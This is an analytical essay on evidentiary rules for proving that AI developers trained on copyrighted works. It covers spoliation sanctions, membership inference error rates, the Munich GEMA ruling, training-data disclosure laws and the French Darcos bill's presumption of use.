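A federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the side that lost them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this *adverse inference* only after a finding that the side intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The rule applies only to records that the side had a duty to keep, and that duty begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable.

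These conditions could matter to the authors who are suing OpenAI over two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which they believe came from a pirate library. OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, before the authors sued, and said it was no longer using them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. It would help the authors a lot if those messages showed that employees expected lawsuits. Without such messages, a company that deletes its data early may face no penalty, even though nobody can check its account afterwards.

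### Which tests a jury may hear about

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers expert testimony has to show that it probably rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it gives wrong results.

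An outsider who ran a membership inference test on a closed model would have trouble stating the test's error rate, but one who had planted random canaries could give an upper limit on the false positive rate.

The rule also applies to a developer that offers a negative test in its defense, but the error rate that matters then is the false negative rate. A test with a 1% false positive rate can still miss 96% of the documents a developer did use. A judge who asked only about false positives would not learn this, and could let a jury hear that the test "found no evidence" of a document.

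### The Munich lyrics case

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favor of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI about the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The judges compared its answers with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that they were too long and complex to match by chance. They held that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this counted as reproducing them under copyright law.

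The French deputy Éric Bothorel wanted to write the same principle into French law. In *Amendement N° 24* (2026), he acknowledged that the Munich judgment was not yet final.

German judges must be convinced of a fact to the point where no doubt remains for practical purposes, which is a higher standard than "more likely than not". The reasoning about chance easily meets it. Suppose a model that had never trained on a song could guess each next word correctly four times in five, which is a generous assumption. It would get 100 words in a row right about one time in five billion.

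That calculation rules out coincidence but does not identify the copy the model learned from. The lyrics could have come from a licensed database or from hundreds of fan pages. GEMA didn't need to know which, because it was enforcing rights in the lyrics themselves. A lyrics website that accused OpenAI of scraping its pages would need more evidence, such as the chatbot reproducing a typing error found only on that site. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot wasn't searching the web, since a chatbot with search could copy the lyrics from a page it had just opened.

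### What developers have to publish

Disclosure laws may not make lawsuits like these much easier. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, the French deputy Maurel (2026) explains that a provider that scraped the web has to list only the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

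If a provider scraped ten million domains, nine million could be missing from its list of them, so a publisher that doesn't find its site there learns very little. If the site is listed, the publisher learns that the provider took something from it, but not which pages. The publisher's articles may also have reached the provider through other people's sites.

The template also asks whether the provider trained on users' interactions with its model. Answering "no" would put a denial like Anthropic's on the public record, where a regulator could hold the company to it, but Mestre could not check the answer from the summary.

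California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. For a model trained on the web, the answer about copyrighted material will almost always be yes, so an author can't learn from it whether a particular book was used. Neither law requires enough detail to prove that a source was excluded.

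The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (March 10, 2026) asks for a list that identifies every copyrighted item in the training data. If complete and true, the list could show that the developer had not trained on an exact copy of a work. But it would be hard to compile, because copyright arises without registration and most web pages contain somebody's protected work. A list of every document's web address and hash would be more practical. Developers could compile it automatically, and owners could look up their own pages, although they would not find reworded copies.

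### Proposals to shift the burden

Under the resolution, if a developer did not fully meet the transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used any relevant protected work, either in training or in answering users' queries. This would be a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that it would stand unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs.

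The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which would have to propose the law. In November, Burnod (2026) reported in *IA et droit d'auteur* that rights holders' groups were pressing President Macron and his ministers to back a European initiative, and that twelve member states would probably make a request the next day.

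The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, uses a similar penalty. A copyright owner could subpoena a developer's training records, and a court would presume copying if the developer did not comply.

Under a French bill named after the senator Laure Darcos, a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work as soon as any indication made this plausible (Sénat, *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026). The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed its system, or from what the system produced. The provider could then try to prove that it had not used the work. The presumption would apply whether or not the provider had met its disclosure duties.

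The Conseil d’Etat, France's highest administrative court and an adviser on legislation, found no constitutional or European obstacle to the bill. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) stresses that judges would presume use, not infringement. A developer could still argue that its use was legal under the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy material they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The Parliament's resolution separates use from infringement less carefully, since one of its recitals says that presumed use triggers the legal consequences of infringement.

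According to the Conseil d'État, an indication could be the system's answers, an expert report, a scientific article, or facts revealed in discovery abroad. Documents from the lawsuits in New York could therefore help a French publisher in Paris. The Conseil also recommended applying the presumption to companies that train models as well as those that build products on them, because a company that only built a chatbot on somebody else's model has no training files to produce. The Senate adopted this change.

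Under a rule like this, Mestre might need to show only that he had typed his drafts into Claude and that Claude later reported much the same finding. Anthropic would then have to produce evidence that it had not trained on the drafts. Even if it failed, the presumption would cover only their text, not the finding.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on April 8. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French law journal, defended it, arguing that secrecy about training data leaves authors unable to enforce their rights in court. In June the National Assembly ran out of time to examine the bill (Burnod 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). By November deputies had proposed 110 amendments to its single article. A committee adopted a compromise on November 18 (Burnod 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The next day the far-right National Rally slowed the debate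 by proposing a series of further changes. The centrist EPR group had also tried to delay it (Burnod 2026, *PPL Darcos*). Time ran out again before the deputies could vote (Journal du Net 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

### Is the proof impossible?

In *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni objects that the bill would require developers to prove a negative, which he says is impossible for one particular work among billions of parameters. AI companies made a similar objection to Maurel, asking how anyone could find one item among billions scraped from the web. Maurel replied that a company that chooses its data is responsible for keeping it traceable, as in other industries, and that the bill would encourage developers to document their sources.

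Rudoni is right that nobody can search a model's parameters for a work, but a developer that kept its training files can search those. Once the files are indexed, looking up one text among billions of documents is an ordinary database query. It is harder to decide how much weight to give a search that finds nothing.

Suppose the claimant's indication leaves a judge 80% sure that the developer used a work, and the developer then offers evidence that it did not. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the error rates of the test on the finished model, which Banaei and colleagues measured for single documents.

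| Evidence from the developer | Probability of use afterwards |
|---|---|
| No match in a verified training record, using a search that finds 95% of works that are there | 17% |
| No match in unverified files, where a developer that had used the work would have a 20% chance of handing over an incomplete set | 49% |
| A negative membership inference test on the finished model | 80% |

A developer with a verified record can therefore rebut the presumption comfortably. A developer with unverified files has a roughly even chance of doing so. One with only the finished model would lose, and Rudoni's objection is correct in that case.

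Many developers may be in that position with models they have already trained, but the Senate made the presumption apply to lawsuits already under way. This is hard to reconcile with Maurel's main argument, because a rule cannot encourage anyone to keep records of a training run that finished years ago. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only to runs that begin after the law takes effect. Rights holders would reply that developers always knew about copyright and chose not to keep records. That is a reasonable complaint about developers that deleted data to avoid lawsuits, but not about those that never expected to need it.

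Rudoni also asks why the law needs a presumption, given that the Conseil d'État suggests a developer could ask for a court-appointed expert. A claimant can already request one. The presumption is needed because an expert can only examine records that exist. When the records are missing, the claimant loses under the ordinary rule and the developer loses under the presumption, so only the presumption gives the developer a reason to keep them.

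This incentive works only if judges accept good records as a sufficient answer. A judge could insist that the developer also rule out every translation and paraphrase, which no search can do. Developers would then gain little from keeping records and might find it cheaper to pay rights holders. According to a summary by the Sénat, the bill's sponsors hope the bill will lead to licensing deals. A deal would compensate the rights holder but would not show whether the model had learned from the work.

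### How strong should the indication be?

Rudoni's better objection is that the bill requires too little evidence from the claimant. Works in the same genre usually resemble each other, so he expects almost any output to count as an indication that a work was used. The phrase about resemblances that he attributes to the bill is not in the Senate's text, but Maurel does suggest that output in an artist's style could be enough.

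Suppose models trained on a painter's pictures produce a convincing imitation 60% of the time, and models trained only on similar painters do so 50% of the time. An imitation would then be very weak evidence that a model trained on the painter's pictures, raising a 50% probability to about 55%. If the law required the developer to disprove use of the pictures at that point, a developer without records would lose cases that were close to even.

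*Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring several serious indications that agree with one another. Requiring them to be serious would help, but the number of indications is a poor measure of their strength. Five independent resemblances like the one above would raise the suspicion to about 71%. A log showing that the developer had downloaded a book of the painter's work might be 50 times as likely to exist if the developer had trained on it as if it had not, and that log alone would raise the suspicion to 98%.

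Even a log showing that a developer downloaded a work does not prove that it trained a model on that work. In a 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books but had trained its models on selected subsets of its library. If a book had been in the library but not in any of those subsets, a French court could reasonably presume that Anthropic had trained on it, and Anthropic's records of which books it selected would be the natural evidence to rebut that presumption.

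*Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have protected developers differently, by lifting the presumption for any provider that met its transparency duties under the AI Act. The committee rejected it. That seems right, because a provider can fully comply with those duties without revealing whether it used a particular work. The European Parliament's version also lets a developer avoid the presumption by being transparent, but it requires a far more detailed list.

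### Presuming that a derived model is tainted

These rules all cover a developer's own use of a work. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a law article, considers developers that train on the output of an illegally trained model. It argues that after a few generations of such training, any copied material may be too diffuse to recognize, and a claimant can no longer show access or similarity.

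The article borrows from a rule of American criminal procedure that bars evidence obtained through an illegal search, known as the "fruit of the poisonous tree". Its version would work like this:

1. A court finds that a developer infringed copyright in training an original model.
2. Courts then presume that later models are tainted if their developers derived them principally from the original's outputs or weights.
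3. The developer of a later model can rebut this by proving that it has an independent and lawful origin, or that the developer has rebuilt it to remove the taint.

Asking the later developer for this evidence is reasonable because it knows which models it used to generate training data. The later developer doesn't need the original developer's records because a court has already ruled on the original model.

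The word "principally" is harder to interpret. If courts went by share of the training data, the presumption probably would not cover Adobe Firefly, whose training images were about 5% AI-generated, however much it had learned from the AI-generated ones. A better measure would require a control model.

The claimant would also need some evidence that one model came from the other. Tests on the weights don't detect distillation, so the presumption would rarely apply to distilled models unless the developer's records or the original company's logs showed the connection. Under the article's proposal, a developer could remove the taint through verifiable unlearning, but most approximate methods leave so much behind that the developer would usually have to retrain from an untainted starting point.
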